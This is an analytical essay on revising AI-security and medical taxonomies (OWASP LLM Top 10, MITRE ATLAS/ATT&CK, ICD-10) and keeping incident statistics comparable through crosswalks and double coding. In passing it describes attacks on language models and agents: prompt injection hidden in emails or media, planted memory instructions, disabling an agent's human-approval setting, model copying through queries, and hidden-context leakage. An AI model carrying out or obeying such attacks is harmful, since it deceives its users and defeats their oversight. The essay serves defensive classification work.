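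| Groups of cases | Detection | Response | Owner | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disguising malware; disabling antivirus software | Different | Different | Often different | Separate entries |
| Changing a Windows firewall; changing a cloud firewall | Different logs | Similar | Often different | Sub-entries |
| Trying many passwords on one account; trying one password on many accounts | Different patterns | Similar | Same | Sub-entries |
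| Prompt injection by a user; prompt injection through a web page | Different inputs | Similar | Usually the same | Sub-entries |
| Phishing emails by a person; phishing emails by a language model | Similar | Same | Same | No split |

The test is broader than Eticas's rule, which splits a risk when it requires two different assessment methods. That rule suits an auditor, but it would turn many sub-entries into separate categories if used alone. For example, a security team restoring a firewall's settings needs to know that the firewall changed before it needs to know which brand of log recorded the change.

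A long list of techniques in a category is a good reason to look for a split, but its length doesn't justify a split or show where to make one. A separate entry can also make a problem look more important, so wanting to draw attention to a problem is a poor reason to give it its own entry.

People must also be able to tell the two groups apart using the information they normally have, a condition MITRE's tactic split meets only partly. If an alert records only that a security program stopped, an analyst may not know whether an intruder disabled it or it crashed. Analysts can file uncertain cases like this under a parent entry. Without one, they have to guess, and their guesses are counted as if they were facts.

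MITRE will have to make the same decision about ATLAS. The July 2026 data file still had a single Defense Evasion tactic, and the test suggests that it should be split too. Attackers can hide a prompt injection in an email with invisible characters, which a defender can find by scanning the text and remove before a model reads it. But if an attacker changes an agent's configuration to turn off human approval, the defender has to stop the agent, restore the settings and check everything it did in the meantime. If MITRE splits the tactic, it should give both halves new codes and keep the old code for the old meaning.

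## Merging, renaming and widening categories

Splitting gives users more entries to learn, and a fixed-length list has little room for splits. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications always has ten entries, so its volunteers mostly merge, rename and widen them. They published the first edition in 2023, the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026.

### Where each OWASP entry went

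Published summaries of OWASP's 2025 changes contradict each other. *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025 Leaders Guide* (2025) describes Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption as "completely new" and says Model Theft was dropped. According to The Cyber Panel (2025), a security blog, OWASP merged Model Theft into a broader category. But the blog counts Excessive Agency as new in 2025, although that category was eighth on the first list.

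OWASP's own text documents most of these changes. OWASP (2024) says it expanded the old Denial of Service entry into Unbounded Consumption and also expanded Excessive Agency. The names and ranks for the 2026 edition come from HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, and HackerDNA's staff checked them against OWASP's release. In the table, 7 in the 2025 column means LLM07:2025.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Main change |
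| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Prompt Injection | 1 Prompt Injection | 1 Prompt Injection | Wider scope in 2026 |
| 2 Insecure Output Handling | 5 Improper Output Handling | 10 Improper Output Handling | New name in 2025, wider scope in 2026 |
| 3 Training Data Poisoning | 4 Data and Model Poisoning | 5 Data and Model Poisoning | New name and wider scope in 2025, slightly wider in 2026 |
| 4 Model Denial of Service | 10 Unbounded Consumption | 6 Unbounded Consumption | Merger with part of Model Theft in 2025 |
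| 5 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3 Supply Chain | 4 Supply Chain | Shorter name in 2025 |
| 6 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Rank only |
| 7 Insecure Plugin Design | No single successor | No single successor | Removal in 2025 |
| 8 Excessive Agency | 6 Excessive Agency | 3 Excessive Agency | Wider scope in 2025 |
| 9 Overreliance | 9 Misinformation | 7 Misinformation | New name and scope in 2025 |
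| 10 Model Theft | 10 Unbounded Consumption, for copying through queries | 6 Unbounded Consumption, for copying through queries | Partial merger in 2025 |
| None | 7 System Prompt Leakage | 8 Hidden Context Exposure | Addition in 2025, new name and wider scope in 2026 |
| None | 8 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Addition in 2025 |

In the OWASP LLM Top 10, only LLM01 has stood for the same entry in all three editions. LLM07 first stood for insecure plugins, then leaked system prompts, and now misinformation. Microsoft's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Mapping*, which matches security features to the list, still uses the 2023 codes, so its LLM07 row lists checks on plugins. Someone who looked up the code alone in the current edition would think those checks catch false answers. Microsoft prints the 2023 name next to the code, which is enough to prevent this mistake.

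### What the 2025 edition merged and dropped

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* bases the merger on a class of vulnerability that three kinds of attack share. When an application lets users run the model too much, an attacker can crash the service, run up its owner's bill or copy the model. To copy the model, the attacker sends it many queries and trains another model on the answers. Limiting requests hinders all three attacks.

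The other fixes overlap less. OWASP recommends 15 measures, and several help against only one of the problems. For example, hiding the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words makes the model harder to copy but doesn't help an overloaded server. Designing a service to keep partly working under heavy load has no effect on copying.

The merger also left some model thefts without a category that fits. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University define the 2023 entry as unauthorized access to proprietary models through extraction or replication. A thief who breaks into a company's server and copies a model's weights doesn't need to run the model, so the definition of Unbounded Consumption doesn't fit. OWASP does recommend access controls for model repositories, but none of its seven examples describes this kind of theft. The two summaries that disagreed about Model Theft were therefore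 each partly right, and anyone converting old Model Theft records has to check how the thief got the model.

Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes the rise to resources and costs, but its definition of the entry still includes model cloning. The new rank therefore doesn't show whether practitioners have become more or less worried about model theft.

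OWASP's 2024 announcement doesn't mention Insecure Plugin Design, which covered plugins that lacked proper authentication or didn't check their input. Some of these cases fit other entries in the 2025 list. A plugin that runs a model's text as a database query without checking it belongs under Improper Output Handling, and one with more power than it needs belongs under Excessive Agency. A plugin that accepts requests from anyone fits neither very well. Removing the category therefore creates as much work for people with old records as splitting it would.

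### What a fixed length of ten does

OWASP added two entries in 2025, one on System Prompt Leakage and one on embeddings, the numerical representations of text that many applications use to search documents. OWASP says the community strongly requested the first after real exploits and also wanted guidance on embeddings. Because the list has only ten places, OWASP had to remove two existing entries. It eliminated one through the merger and dropped Insecure Plugin Design. It may also have had good reasons for both changes that were unrelated to the limit.

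The OWASP LLM Top 10 neither added nor removed an entry in 2026. The security company Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, describes this as choosing "consolidation over new categories" and approves. Widening existing entries spares users another round of removals, but it is also the easiest option for a list that is already full, even where a separate entry would be more useful.

Ranks on such a list are relative, so a category can fall without the problem getting smaller. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth in 2026 although its scope grew. It now includes terminals and code editors that obey control codes in a model's output, and programs that automatically fetch images or other resources mentioned there. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, while HackerDNA says that developers already know how to fix this one.

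Being in last place also puts Improper Output Handling at risk of being dropped if OWASP adds an entry in the next edition. That would be a pity, because it is one of the clearest entries on the list and has well-known fixes. OWASP could avoid this by keeping a longer catalog with permanent codes and publishing the top ten as a ranking of it. MITRE already does this with CWE, whose annual Top 25 ranks weaknesses without renumbering them.

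### Three entries that widened in 2026

**System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure.** The old entry, OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, covered only the system prompt. In it, OWASP tells developers to keep secrets out of the prompt, as MITRE does for CWE-1427, and not to rely on the model to enforce access rules. The new entry covers everything an application gives the model but doesn't intend users to see. According to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), this includes retrieved policies, user roles, workflows and tool schemas, which describe the tools the model can use.

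The code, name and scope all changed. An old finding of System Prompt Leakage still fits the new entry, so it won't mislead a reader who knows about the change. But a 2025 audit that found no System Prompt Leakage could, because the auditors may never have tried to extract anything beyond the system prompt. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who gets only the names and parameters of an application's tools. The attacker has no password yet, but can use these details to choose a target.

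After a rename, every maintainer should include the former name in the entry's description, as SecureFlag does for hidden context exposure. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, leaves out the old name and writes that the 2026 edition "also identifies hidden context exposure as a distinct risk", which a reader could easily mistake for a new entry.

The wider scope also increases the overlap with Sensitive Information Disclosure. If an attacker extracts a password from a tool description, the password is hidden context, and Invicti would also count the leak as sensitive information disclosure. OWASP could have merged the two entries and freed a place on its list. The best argument against a merger is that tool schemas need their own precautions, such as giving the model only the tools each task requires. That precaution would do little to stop a model from repeating personal data it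 memorized in training.

**Data and Model Poisoning expanded to include the subversion of fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The category's code changed with its rank, but its name stayed the same. Its scope probably grew only slightly, because OWASP's 2025 definition already included manipulated fine-tuning data. HackerDNA describes the 2026 entry as covering corrupted model artifacts as well as data, so the additions are probably attacks that tamper with the training or the resulting model without planting bad data.

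Old reports under this name remain accurate. The harder problem is to distinguish Data and Model Poisoning from Supply Chain, which includes adapters, small add-on files that change how a model behaves. Suppose a company downloads an adapter that someone has secretly trained to misbehave. The guidance under Supply Chain is to check where files come from, which would help next time. But the company also has to replace or retrain the model now, and that guidance is under Data and Model Poisoning, so the incident record should have both labels.

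Prompt Injection was widened in the 2026 edition. Invicti reports that the entry covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that an attacker plants in an agent's persistent memory. Its name and number, LLM01, stayed the same, so a reader can tell only from the year that it changed.

For images, the change is closer to a clarification. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* already had an example of a malicious prompt embedded in an image, so a careful coder would have filed such a case there. The change matters more for memory, because a stored instruction outlasts the original attack. If an attacker plants one instruction and it misdirects 50 sessions, a company could count one prompt injection or 50. Responders also have to clean the memory separately, so ATLAS's sub-technique for memory poisoning seems the better choice for them.

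An old report that a product resisted prompt injection might mislead readers now that the category is wider, because the testers may have used only typed text in a single session. Old reports of successful injections don't have this problem. Readers are more likely to miss the widening of prompt injection than the change to Hidden Context Exposure, whose new name prompts them to check.

### How ATLAS renamed its plugin entry

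OWASP removed its plugin entry, but MITRE kept the one in ATLAS and renamed it from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation in September 2025. MITRE listed this among its updates to existing techniques, printed the previous name beside the new one, and kept the code AML.T0053, so old links still work.

The new name is better for two reasons. "Plugin" was the usual word for a chatbot's add-ons in 2023, but people who build agents now mostly call them tools. "Compromise" suggests that the attacker broke something, but in many attacks on agents, the tool works as its developer intended and the attacker does harm by getting the agent to use it.

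The rename also shifted the category's scope, at least in practice. An old case in which somebody exploited a bug in a plugin fits the new name badly, and an analyst can't see that from the code. MITRE's note about the previous name helps readers find the entry, but MITRE could have added a sentence explaining which old cases still belong there.

Maintainers can test a category's name by asking people to sort a few typical cases using only the name, without the definition. If people regularly leave out cases that the definition includes, the name needs to change. "System Prompt Leakage" would probably fail this test because people wouldn't think to include a stolen tool schema. People would probably put an instruction hidden in a recording under "Prompt Injection", so OWASP had little reason to rename that category. A name that passes shouldn't be changed just to follow fashion, because people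 search old reports by name.

### Models as components and models as actors

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entries include Agent Goal Hijack, Memory and Context Poisoning, and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said in the announcement (OWASP, 2025) that agents had moved from experiments to real deployments and brought "a different class of threats". He also said OWASP would keep updating the LLM list.

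The 2026 LLM list states the boundary between it and the agent list. As Invicti explains, the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, while the agent list covers a model that has become an actor, with tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. For example, a chatbot that explains a store's refund policy is a component, but it becomes an actor if it can also issue refunds and remember customers.

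Many products are in between. A chatbot may remember customers but have no tools, or it may have one tool that only looks up orders. The published descriptions don't make clear whether a model needs all three features to count as an actor, so two coders could reasonably classify the same product differently.

Some risks also fall on both sides of the boundary. Excessive Agency is third on the component list, yet a model without tools can hardly have too much agency. Unbounded Consumption can affect a simple chatbot, but an agent can turn one request into dozens of paid calls. Invicti reports that OWASP refers readers of both entries to the agent list. Prompt injection through memory belongs to both lists too, because the agent list has its own entry for poisoned memory.

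Mend.io advises switching from OWASP's LLM list to its agent list once a model can take actions. Invicti recommends using both, and reports that OWASP considers neither complete on its own. Using both is safer. For example, Cline's bot read bug reports and had access to the project's build system, so Mend.io's rule would have sent its developers to the agent list, but they would still have needed the LLM list's advice on prompt injection.

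OWASP's separate list for agents can make incident counts misleading. In 2024, OWASP explicitly included agentic applications in the scope of its LLM list. A company that filed all its agent incidents under that list in 2025 and now files some only under the agent list will see its LLM totals fall, even if its agents fail as often as before. It can avoid this by coding each incident under both lists where both apply and counting it once in the overall total.

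The agent list also gave OWASP room for ten more risks without making the first list longer, but users now have to choose between lists as well as between entries. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, OWASP publishes the two on different cycles, so a reference from one to the other can become outdated whenever either changes. The first edition of the agent list came out in December 2025 but is dated 2026, which makes it easy to cite the wrong year.

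### When to merge entries

Two entries should be merged when they have the same fix and people can't reliably tell their cases apart from the information they normally have. Crashing a service and running up its bill meet both conditions. In each case, an attacker sends a flood of requests that need a lot of computing power, and the result depends largely on whether the owner's cloud account automatically buys more. The request log could be identical in both cases, and the owner should limit usage either way.

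Copying a model through queries meets the conditions only partly. The requests may look like ordinary heavy use, but some of the best defenses are different. I would make it a sub-entry, if the

 list had any. Stealing a file of weights from a server meets neither condition, because it leaves different evidence and calls for different protection.

If two categories have the same fix but coders can easily tell them apart, merging them saves little effort and discards useful information. If the fixes differ but coders keep confusing the categories, merging them will make the labels more consistent but the advice worse. In that case, the maintainer should try clearer definitions or ask for the missing detail on the reporting form before merging.

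The main drawback of merging categories is that the new totals don't show how many cases belong to each old category. Suppose a company recorded 40 overload attacks and ten attempts to copy its model under the old entries, then 60 cases under the merged entry, Unbounded Consumption, the next year. The extra ten could all be overload attacks, or attempts to copy the model could have doubled. The company can find out only if it kept a more specific label on each case, or enough of the original evidence to classify the cases again.

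OWASP has already written most of the labels a company would need to distinguish the risks grouped under Unbounded Consumption. Four of the category's seven examples describe overload or runaway costs, two describe copying a model through its answers, and one describes stealing information about a model through a side channel. But OWASP numbers the examples only by their order on the page, so the numbers could change in any edition. Permanent codes would let companies record the detail without lengthening the top ten. The people assigning the codes would also need an "unspecified" option for uncertain cases.

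## Keeping counts comparable across versions

A company that kept detailed labels before a merger can still count its cases the old way afterwards. Few companies will have such labels for every revision, so they end up comparing one set of cases last year with a different set this year. Five habits prevent most of the damage:

1. Never reuse an identifier for a new scope.
2. Record the version of the taxonomy with every label.
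3. Publish a crosswalk that software can read.
4. Keep the raw description of each case, so that someone can classify it again.
5. Double-code a sample, which means classifying the same cases under both the old version and the new one.

The first two rules take almost no effort to follow. MITRE broke the first with TA0005, and OWASP breaks it in most editions because its codes are ranks. Eight of the ten codes in its list for language-model applications changed meaning in 2026. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) warns that this affects anyone who tied controls, a test suite or a security questionnaire to the 2025 codes. Copying the year along with the code, as in LLM06:2025, avoids the problem.

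The date of a case can't replace the version, because someone may classify an incident from 2024 in 2026.

In practice, a category needs a new code only if an edit to its definition would move already classified cases into or out of it. If the edit only adds an example or fixes a confusing phrase, the code can stay. Taken literally, the first rule would require a new code after every edit, and users would soon have far too many codes.

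Keeping raw descriptions takes more discipline, because people tend to write down only what the current categories require. To check its 2026 ranking, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Invicti reports that only 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The other 1,075, about one in seven, are unlikely to be classifiable under a later edition either.

### What each crosswalk relation allows

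How the old and new entries in a crosswalk relate determines whether a program can convert the records or people have to review them again.

Medicine has clear examples of every relation. In 1999 the United States switched its death statistics from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 and ICD-10). *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes what changed.

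| Old to new | Medical example | Security example | Converting old records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One to one | Suicide became intentional self-harm | T1562.004, disabling a system firewall, became T1686 | Automatic, if the scope and the coding rules stayed the same |
| One to many | One code for heart attacks became six, mostly by the part of the heart affected | Defense Evasion became Stealth and Defense Impairment | Recoding, unless another stored field settles it |
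| Many to one | Three codes for ordinary high blood pressure became one | T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006 became T1685 | Automatic, with a loss of detail |
| Many to many | Transport deaths, once grouped by vehicle, are now grouped by who was hurt | OWASP's 2023 entries on plugins and agency now overlap with its 2025 entries on output handling and agency | Recoding |

When a category is split, a program can sometimes assign old records to the new categories. ICD-9 had one code for uremia, a result of kidney failure, but ICD-10 has a separate code for uremia in babies less than 28 days old. Death records include age, so a program can choose the right code. A program can also reassign old Defense Evasion alerts that include a technique code, because MITRE lists the tactic each technique moved to. If an alert includes only the tactic, a person has to reclassify it.

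If a revision merges entries, an analyst can add their old counts together to match the new version, but can't divide the new counts back into the old entries. If a revision splits an entry, the analyst can continue the old series by adding the new entries together, provided that no cases entered or left the group. In a many-to-many change, counts can't be converted in either direction, but the analyst can still look for a larger group of entries that kept the same cases overall, and count that. For example, the total for all transport deaths was almost unaffected by the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, although the groups inside it were rearranged.

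A crosswalk needs one row for each pair of linked entries, with both codes, both versions, the type of relation, and any condition for choosing between successors. It also needs a row for every old entry that has no successor, so that a program reports those cases instead of dropping them.

Few AI taxonomies are ready for this kind of conversion. Golpayegani and colleagues found that most AI risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers. Exceptions include the taxonomies of Eticas, IBM and the AI Vulnerability Database, the last of which has a defined data format. The researchers don't count the MIT repository's spreadsheets as machine-readable, but a plain spreadsheet with stable codes would be enough for nearly all crosswalk conversions.

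Maintainers can also take names for the relations from SKOS, a web standard for publishing vocabularies, which has terms for exact, broader, narrower and related matches. Users who see a narrower match know that some old cases belong somewhere else, which they couldn't learn from a bare arrow between two codes.

### OWASP's version-pinned mappings

Crosswalks between different taxonomies can become outdated whenever either side changes. In the 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications, OWASP put links to other frameworks under each entry. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition has a single appendix instead, which maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and cites the version of each:

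- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- the AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI, both from the US standards agency NIST
- OWASP's list for agents, its guidance on data security for generative AI, and its system for scoring AI vulnerabilities
- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

Citing the version of a taxonomy, or "pinning" it, makes each reference unambiguous. For example, TA0005 means Defense Evasion in ATT&CK version 18 but Stealth in version 19, so a mapping that uses this ID should also cite the version.

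Pinning doesn't keep the mapping current, though. OWASP (2026) released the list on August 3. MITRE issued new major versions of ATT&CK and CWE in October, and it updates ATLAS every month. A user who wants current codes now has to look up the pinned version in OWASP's entry, then follow MITRE's record of changes to the latest one. The second step is easy when MITRE has named a replacement, but otherwise it may require a new judgment. This is still much better than an undated link, which gives the user no starting point.

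These mappings are for finding relevant guidance, not for converting counts. The same is true of OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), a separate open-source project that links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. A company can use it to find which controls address a risk and where it has gaps, but controls are safeguards, so they have no cases to count. Even a link between two categories may cover only part of one of them. For example, moving every Excessive Agency case to CWE-250, which covers unnecessary privileges, would overcount that weakness.

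### How health statisticians double-coded 1.85 million deaths

Anderson and colleagues at the National Center for Health Statistics, which compiles the national death figures, took deaths from 1996 that already had an ICD-9 cause and reclassified them under ICD-10. One program coded each condition a doctor had written on the death certificate, and a second applied international rules to choose the underlying cause.

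They could do this because the center had kept electronic files of what the certificates contained, as well as the final cause of death. But when new information changed a cause of death, officials had corrected the final record and not the stored certificate data, so the team had to leave out about 40,000 deaths. For the same reason, anyone who corrects a label in an incident database should correct the description too.

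The comparison covered 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. Most of the rest had certificates that the software had rejected and nobody had yet coded by hand. The software had trouble with rare causes, deaths in childbirth and complications of surgery, among others, so the rejected certificates weren't a random sample. The team therefore published no ratio for a cause if fewer than half of its deaths were in the comparison.

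The comparability ratio for each cause of death is the number of deaths assigned to it under ICD-10 divided by the number assigned to it under ICD-9. Both counts cover the same deaths, so a ratio above 1 means that ICD-10 assigns more of them to that cause.

| Cause of death | Under ICD-9 | Under ICD-10 | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | 0.6947 to 0.7016 |
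| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | 1.5398 to 1.5675 |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.9962 | 0.9952 to 0.9972 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.0000 | 0.9957 to 1.0043 |
| Syphilis | 33 | 21 | 0.6364 | 0.4043 to 0.8685 |

The influenza and pneumonia ratio is the best argument for double coding. Of the deaths in this category, 30% moved to other categories under ICD-10 because the rule for choosing between several conditions on a certificate had changed. A crosswalk would show only a one-to-one change from codes 480–487 to codes J10–J18. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more illnesses, so if a certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, for example, the death is now more likely to count as a stroke.

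Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, but nearly all of that drop came from the switch to ICD-10. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.6982 gives 64,144, the count ICD-10 would have produced for that year, so the real decline was about 0.7%.

MITRE could cause a similar break in its weakness counts without editing any entries. People disagree about whether to label a case by how the attacker got in or by the flaw a developer can repair. If MITRE told everyone to label the repairable flaw, many prompt injection cases would move out of CWE-1427, even though its code, name and definition stayed the same. A crosswalk wouldn't show this shift because the entries would be unchanged, but coding the same sample of cases under both the old and new guidance would.

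For Alzheimer's disease, the main change was in the definition. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis on the death certificate and classified wording such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia. ICD-10 counts any mention of Alzheimer's. Classifying the same deaths under ICD-10 instead of ICD-9 moved the disease from outside the ten leading causes of death to eighth. Rankings of AI risks based on incident counts are just as sensitive to where category boundaries are drawn.

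Cases can move in and out of a category even when the ratio of its counts under two versions is 1. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both versions, but the interval around its ratio has some width. That could not happen if every death had stayed in the category, so some deaths must have moved out and an equal number moved in. Maintainers should publish how many cases entered and left each category, as well as the ratio.

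Double coding can also expose a rule that users won't want. ICD-10 classified a death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that a motor vehicle was involved, which cut the count by 15%. The United States then included any vehicle accident on a highway or road, and the ratio of the new count to the old rose from 0.8527 to 0.9754. A maintainer who double-codes a draft can fix such a rule before anyone uses the new version.

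### A worked example

The same method works for AI incidents on a much smaller scale. In a hypothetical example, a maintainer widens the prompt injection category to include instructions planted in an agent's memory. To measure the effect, two trained coders classify 500 incidents from the last year the old version was in use under both definitions.

| | In the new category | Not in the new category | Total |
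| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the old category | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Not in the old category | 20 | 440 | 460 |
| Total | 58 | 442 | 500 |

The comparability ratio is 58 ÷ 40 = 1.45. The full database had 50 cases under the old definition that year and 87 under the new one the next year, an apparent increase of 74%. Multiplying the first count by the ratio gives 50 × 1.45 = 72.5, the probable number of cases under the new definition that year. Growth from 72.5 to 87 is 20%, so most of the apparent increase came from the revision.

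A different sample of 500 would have given a slightly different ratio. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(only old + only new) ÷ (old total × new total)]

The standard error of the log ratio is √[(2 + 20) ÷ (40 × 58)], or about 0.097. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.45 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.097) to 1.45 × e^(1.96 × 0.097), which is about 1.20 to 1.75. Multiplying 50 by each of these limits and dividing 87 by the result gives a range for growth of about −1% to 45%, so the maintainer can't be sure there was any growth.

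The 38 cases that stayed in the category don't appear in the formula's numerator, because only cases that move create uncertainty about the ratio. Coders should therefore classify the same incidents under both definitions. If they had used separate samples of 500 incidents for each definition, the same totals would have given a much wider interval, about 0.99 to 2.13.

The interval for growth is still too narrow, because it ignores chance variation in the yearly counts. With the same underlying risk, a year with 50 cases could easily have had 43 or 58. If incidents occur independently, including this variation widens the interval to about −19% to 78%. But attacks often come in campaigns, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

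Double-coding more incidents would reduce the uncertainty in the ratio but not the random variation in yearly counts. With 2,000 double-coded incidents and the same proportions, the ratio's interval would shrink to about 1.32 to 1.60, and the growth estimate would narrow to between 9% and 32%, again ignoring yearly variation. This would take four times as much work.

### When the mix of cases changes

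A comparability ratio calculated for one year is right for another only if the mix of cases is similar. For Alzheimer's disease, that stopped being true within two years. Under ICD-9, deaths from Alzheimer's rose from 21,397 in 1996 to 22,725 in 1998. Deaths from presenile dementia, nearly all of which ICD-10 moves to Alzheimer's, rose faster, from 11,877 to 15,672. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio had risen from 1.55 to at least 1.69 by 1998 and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

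The interval calculated from the 1996 deaths, 1.54 to 1.57, contains none of these later values. The huge sample made the estimate for 1996 very precise, but it couldn't be used to predict how fast doctors would change what they wrote on death certificates.

Attacks on AI change much faster than causes of death. Suppose the maintainer in the invented example applied the ratio of 1.45 to counts from 2023. Few agents had persistent memory then, so there were hardly any memory attacks for the old definition to miss. The correction would add cases to 2023 that never happened and make later growth look smaller than it was.

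The choice of year also affects how the ratio can be used. A sample from before the revision can be used to estimate the old year's count under the new definition. To continue the old series, the maintainer needs a sample from after the revision. If memory attacks had doubled by then and everything else stayed the same, the ratio would be 78 ÷ 40 = 1.95, and the 87 new cases would correspond to about 45 old ones. Cases would then have fallen by 11% under the old definition but risen by 20% under the new one. Both results would be correct, so anyone reporting the trend has to state which definition they used.

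Double-coding a smaller sample every year is therefore safer than double-coding one large sample at the revision. A maintainer with monthly releases needn't double-code after every release, because only changes that move cases between entries affect the counts.

A ratio for the whole database may also be wrong for part of it. CDC, the American public health agency, cautions against applying its ratios to figures for a particular age, race or sex, because causes of death may differ between these groups. Similarly, a ratio from all AI incidents might be far off for hospitals if they use few agents with memory.

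AI datasets are often too small for reliable ratios. Anderson and colleagues generally published no ratio for a cause with fewer than 20 deaths under either version. Syphilis barely met that threshold, and the interval for its ratio runs from 0.40 to 0.87, so the new version could have reduced the count by anywhere from 13% to 60%. CWE-1427 has 29 linked vulnerability records, so if MITRE split it in two, at least one of the new entries would have fewer than 20.

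Sampling makes little sense with only 29 records, because someone could read them all in a day and assign the new codes directly. For rare attacks in a large database, a maintainer can double-code every case in the entries that the revision affects, plus a random sample of the rest to catch cases that unexpectedly move from other entries. Each case in the random sample must be given more weight in the totals because it represents many others. If this still gives too few cases, the maintainer should draw a visible break in the chart and make no claim about growth across it.

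### Recoding the whole archive with language models

Language models make it practical to reclassify every old case instead of a sample. Full recoding solves the problem of a changing mix because it recounts each year directly, rather than applying a correction from another year. It also works for many-to-many changes and for small parts of a database. A tool like Mylius's could recode a database of several thousand incidents in days.

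The drawback is that a systematic mistake by the model looks like an effect of the revision. Conventional software has the same problem. In the American study, tuberculosis deaths fell by 15% under ICD-10, but a small part of the drop came from an error in the software's decision tables. For bacterial infections in newborns, software errors caused most of a 9% fall, and the statisticians expected the category to grow once they fixed the errors. They could trace those errors because the program followed written rules. A language model's mistakes are harder to trace because its explanation for a label may not describe how it produced that label.

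Small error rates can badly distort the count for a rare category. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an archive has 10,000 incidents and 200 of them involve memory poisoning. A model finds 180 of those (90%) but also mislabels 196 of the other 9,800 (2%) as memory poisoning. It reports 376 cases, nearly twice the true number, although it labeled about 98% of the archive correctly. Because overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in a rare category, people have to check a sample of the model's labels in each important category.

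If the coder and the categories change at the same time, a jump in the counts could come from either. This would happen if people classified new incidents while a model recoded the old ones. The same model should classify incidents from before and after the revision, using the same instructions. It should also classify a sample of the old incidents under the old definitions. Comparing those labels with the original human ones shows how much of the change comes from the coder.

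Some old reports will lack the information that the new categories require. A news story from 2023 may say that a chatbot followed a hidden instruction, but not whether the chatbot stored it. A model will often pick the most likely answer even when the report doesn't support it, so it needs an explicit option for "not enough information", and the maintainer should publish how often it used that option in each year. The model may also have learned about a famous incident from later articles and fill in details that the record lacks, which would give well-known cases fuller labels than obscure ones. Asking the model to quote the passage that supports each label makes these additions easier to catch.

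Using a language model to recode an archive of AI attacks is also unusually risky, because reports on prompt injection often reproduce the malicious instructions and the model could follow them. The model should have no tools, and the program around it should accept only codes from a fixed list. An embedded instruction could then still cause a wrong label, but nothing else.

The maintainer should keep the original labels in the database next to the new ones, because otherwise nobody can check whether the recoding was right. Each new label needs a record of the taxonomy version, the date, the model's name and version, and the instructions the model received, because companies retire models and a later one may classify the same cases differently.

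People still need to code the hardest cases. The software could not code about 20% of the American death records, more than 450,000 in all, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand by the time of the report. In an archive of AI incidents, the difficult cases will probably include the newest kinds of attack, which are usually the reason for revising the taxonomy. Maintainers should therefore assign most of the human recoding time to the difficult cases and leave the routine ones to the model.

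## Testing whether people can apply the revised categories

Recoding an archive is worth the effort only if the new categories work. A maintainer can test them by checking how often two coders give a case the same label, how many cases end up in the residual category, and whether a label helps someone fix or prevent the failure. A revision can improve one of these while making another worse, so it is best to measure all three under both the old and new versions.

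### Agreement between coders, and what a split costs

Two people will sometimes agree by luck, especially when they have few categories to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement is the share of cases that one coder puts in a category multiplied by the share that the other coder puts there, summed over all the categories.

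Suppose a list has two categories, and two coders each assign half the cases to each category. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. If they agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The maintainer then splits one category into two, and each coder assigns 25% of cases to each new category. Chance agreement falls to 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. If the coders now agree on 78% of cases, kappa is (0.78 − 0.375) ÷ (1 − 0.375), or about 0.65.

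That figure still overstates how well coders agree on the new boundary. Suppose they agree about the two original categories as often as before. In 45 of every 100 cases, both choose the category that the maintainer split, and in 33 of those 45 they also choose the same half. That is 73% agreement, compared with 50% by chance, so kappa for the new boundary alone is about 0.47. Maintainers should report this number separately, because a bad split can be hidden in an average that includes the unchanged categories.

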